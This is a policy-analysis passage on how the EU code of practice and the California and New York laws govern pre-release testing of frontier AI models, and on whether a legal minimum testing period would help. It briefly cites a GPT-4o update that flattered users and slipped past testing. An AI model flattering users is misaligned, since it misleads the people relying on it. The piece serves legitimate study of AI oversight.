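The code requires developers to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR's 15 days with o3 would have included at most 11 business days. Because the 20-day figure is only an example, a developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time. Developers must also provide enough staff and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

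The developer must describe in its report the access and resources it gave the evaluators, so the AI Office should be able to find out how long they had to test the model, even if the public cannot.

Changes made late in development can make earlier tests misleading. Under the code, if a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for releasing it, the developer must repeat the assessment before releasing the changed version. This rule would cover an update that made a model much better at hacking. It might not have covered the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for flattery and so had little reason to think its earlier assessment was out of date.

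### Who decides, and who influences the decision?

The provision of the code that comes closest to addressing delivery commitments requires signatories to describe whether, and by what process, outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to release models. Each model's report must state whether such input informed the decision to release it.

The European Commission's text does not mention contracts or dates, so it is unclear whether that description must include a promised delivery date. A customer is an outsider, which suggests that it should, but a developer could argue that a contract signed months earlier is not "input". The description goes to the AI Office. The public summary needs to cover only the main results and safeguards, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

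The code also sets out a division of responsibilities that the AI Office will presume to be adequate:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitors this work and carries out risk assessments.
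- An internal auditor or similar official checks whether the arrangements are adequate.

The head of product can therefore be responsible both for launching a model on time and for managing its dangers. The separate executive resembles NASA's technical authorities, but the code does not give that executive the power they have to veto a serious risk.

### Two states that dropped a ban

California and New York both considered laws that could have stopped the release of an AI model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill never became law. Its successor, SB 53, takes a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, according to another Assembly analysis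 (California State Assembly).

New York's RAISE Act, as enacted in December 2025, prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement three months later. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the replacement brought the law closer to California's.

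Under both laws, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it releases a model. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also report the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that ran one week of tests with no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that, as long as its own framework allowed it.

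New York forbids large developers to develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This could delay a release, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts and has no section on testing.

### Companies' own frameworks

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Such promises used to be voluntary. If a company's framework requires a test before release and managers skip it to meet a launch date, the company breaks the law as well as its own policy.

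The framework has to describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and reviews the results before release, but the company decides what to promise on each point. Neither law sets a minimum number of tests or days, and neither stops a company from reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model first. A company also has a reason to keep its promises vague, because precise ones are easier to break.

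OpenAI's framework leaves much to the judgement of the company's leaders. It allows the company to classify models on a precautionary basis, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so a regulator enforcing the framework would have had no grounds to demand more tests before that launch.

A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. On a plain reading, managers could drop a required test, release the model the next day and publish the change four weeks later, provided that they did not mislead anyone about their compliance in the meantime. Signatories to the EU code, however, must show the AI Office any change within five business days of approving it.

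New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If a week's delay would cost it $10 million, the fine alone would not be enough to make it finish a week of tests. A lawsuit that made its internal messages public might deter it more.

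The act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. How much the act protects testing may depend on how much that office can require beyond publication, and on whether it uses that power.

### Internal use and government customers

The two state laws define release as making a model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A launch limited to a few trusted partners would normally count as a release, so the developer could not wait until the general launch to publish its report.

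A developer can use a model internally without first publishing a report on it. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another schedule. In California the developer can set the alternative schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. OpenAI took four weeks to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber security to starting its release, so a quarterly summary might have reached the state when customers were already using the model.

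Signatories to the EU code must also judge the risks acceptable before they continue to develop a model or use it themselves. But the full assessment is not due until the model goes on the market, and lighter tests, such as automated ones, can be enough before then.

Both state laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from lawful federal activity. A developer that supplied a model to the Pentagon would presumably still have to publish a report, since the Pentagon is a third party. But the report would not have to cover what the model might do in a lawful military operation, and the developer could remove details for national security reasons. The laws therefore require the least disclosure about the Pentagon, which wants new models within 30 days of public release. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

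### Should there be a minimum testing period?

A legal minimum testing period would protect testers from release dates that others had promised. If every developer had to allow 20 working days for testing, a sales team could not offer a customer a release date that left less time, and customers would know that pressing for one was useless. The minimum would also reduce competitive pressure, which insiders blamed for the short tests of o3. Two companies that would have launched a week apart could both wait four weeks and still launch a week apart, so the first would not lose its lead by testing properly, provided the rule covered both.

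The main weakness of a minimum testing period is that it regulates how long testing lasts instead of how good the tests are. Suppose again that one team needs 60 days on average to find a hidden danger and another needs six.

| Time for testing | Slower team's chance of finding the danger | Faster team's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 11% | 69% |
| Four weeks (20 working days) | 37% | 99% |

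Both teams are more likely to find the danger if they have four weeks. But if a rule set only a minimum number of days, the slower team could comply after four weeks while the faster team would fall short after one, even though the faster team is much more likely to have found the danger. A developer could even comply without testing the model for most of the month.

A minimum testing period could also delay repairs. OpenAI dealt with its flattering GPT-4o update by restoring an older version, and a sensible rule would exempt such rollbacks. If OpenAI had needed to train a new version, a strict four-week minimum would have left users with the faulty model or none. The EU code avoids most of this problem because it requires a new assessment only if a change undermines the case that the model is safe.

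Large companies can more easily afford to wait than small ones. OpenAI kept selling other models after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A start-up with one product and costs of $5 million a week would spend $20 million during a four-week wait before it earned anything. Lawmakers could limit the rule to large developers, as the two states do with many of the duties they impose, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

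Managers may treat the minimum as the normal length of testing and schedule the launch for day 21. That would leave no time to act on a bad result, the problem TSB had when its tests ended the day before its board met. The rule would also have to specify which version of the model must be ready before the testing period begins. If an early version counted, a developer could finish the four weeks before training the model it planned to sell.

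A minimum testing period would probably do more good than harm if it came with a list of tests to complete on the release version. The default could be four weeks, or less if independent evaluators confirmed in writing that they had finished. Developers should not have to wait before restoring an older version or tightening safeguards. A few more days between the last test result and the release decision would give managers time to read the results and, if necessary, call off the launch.
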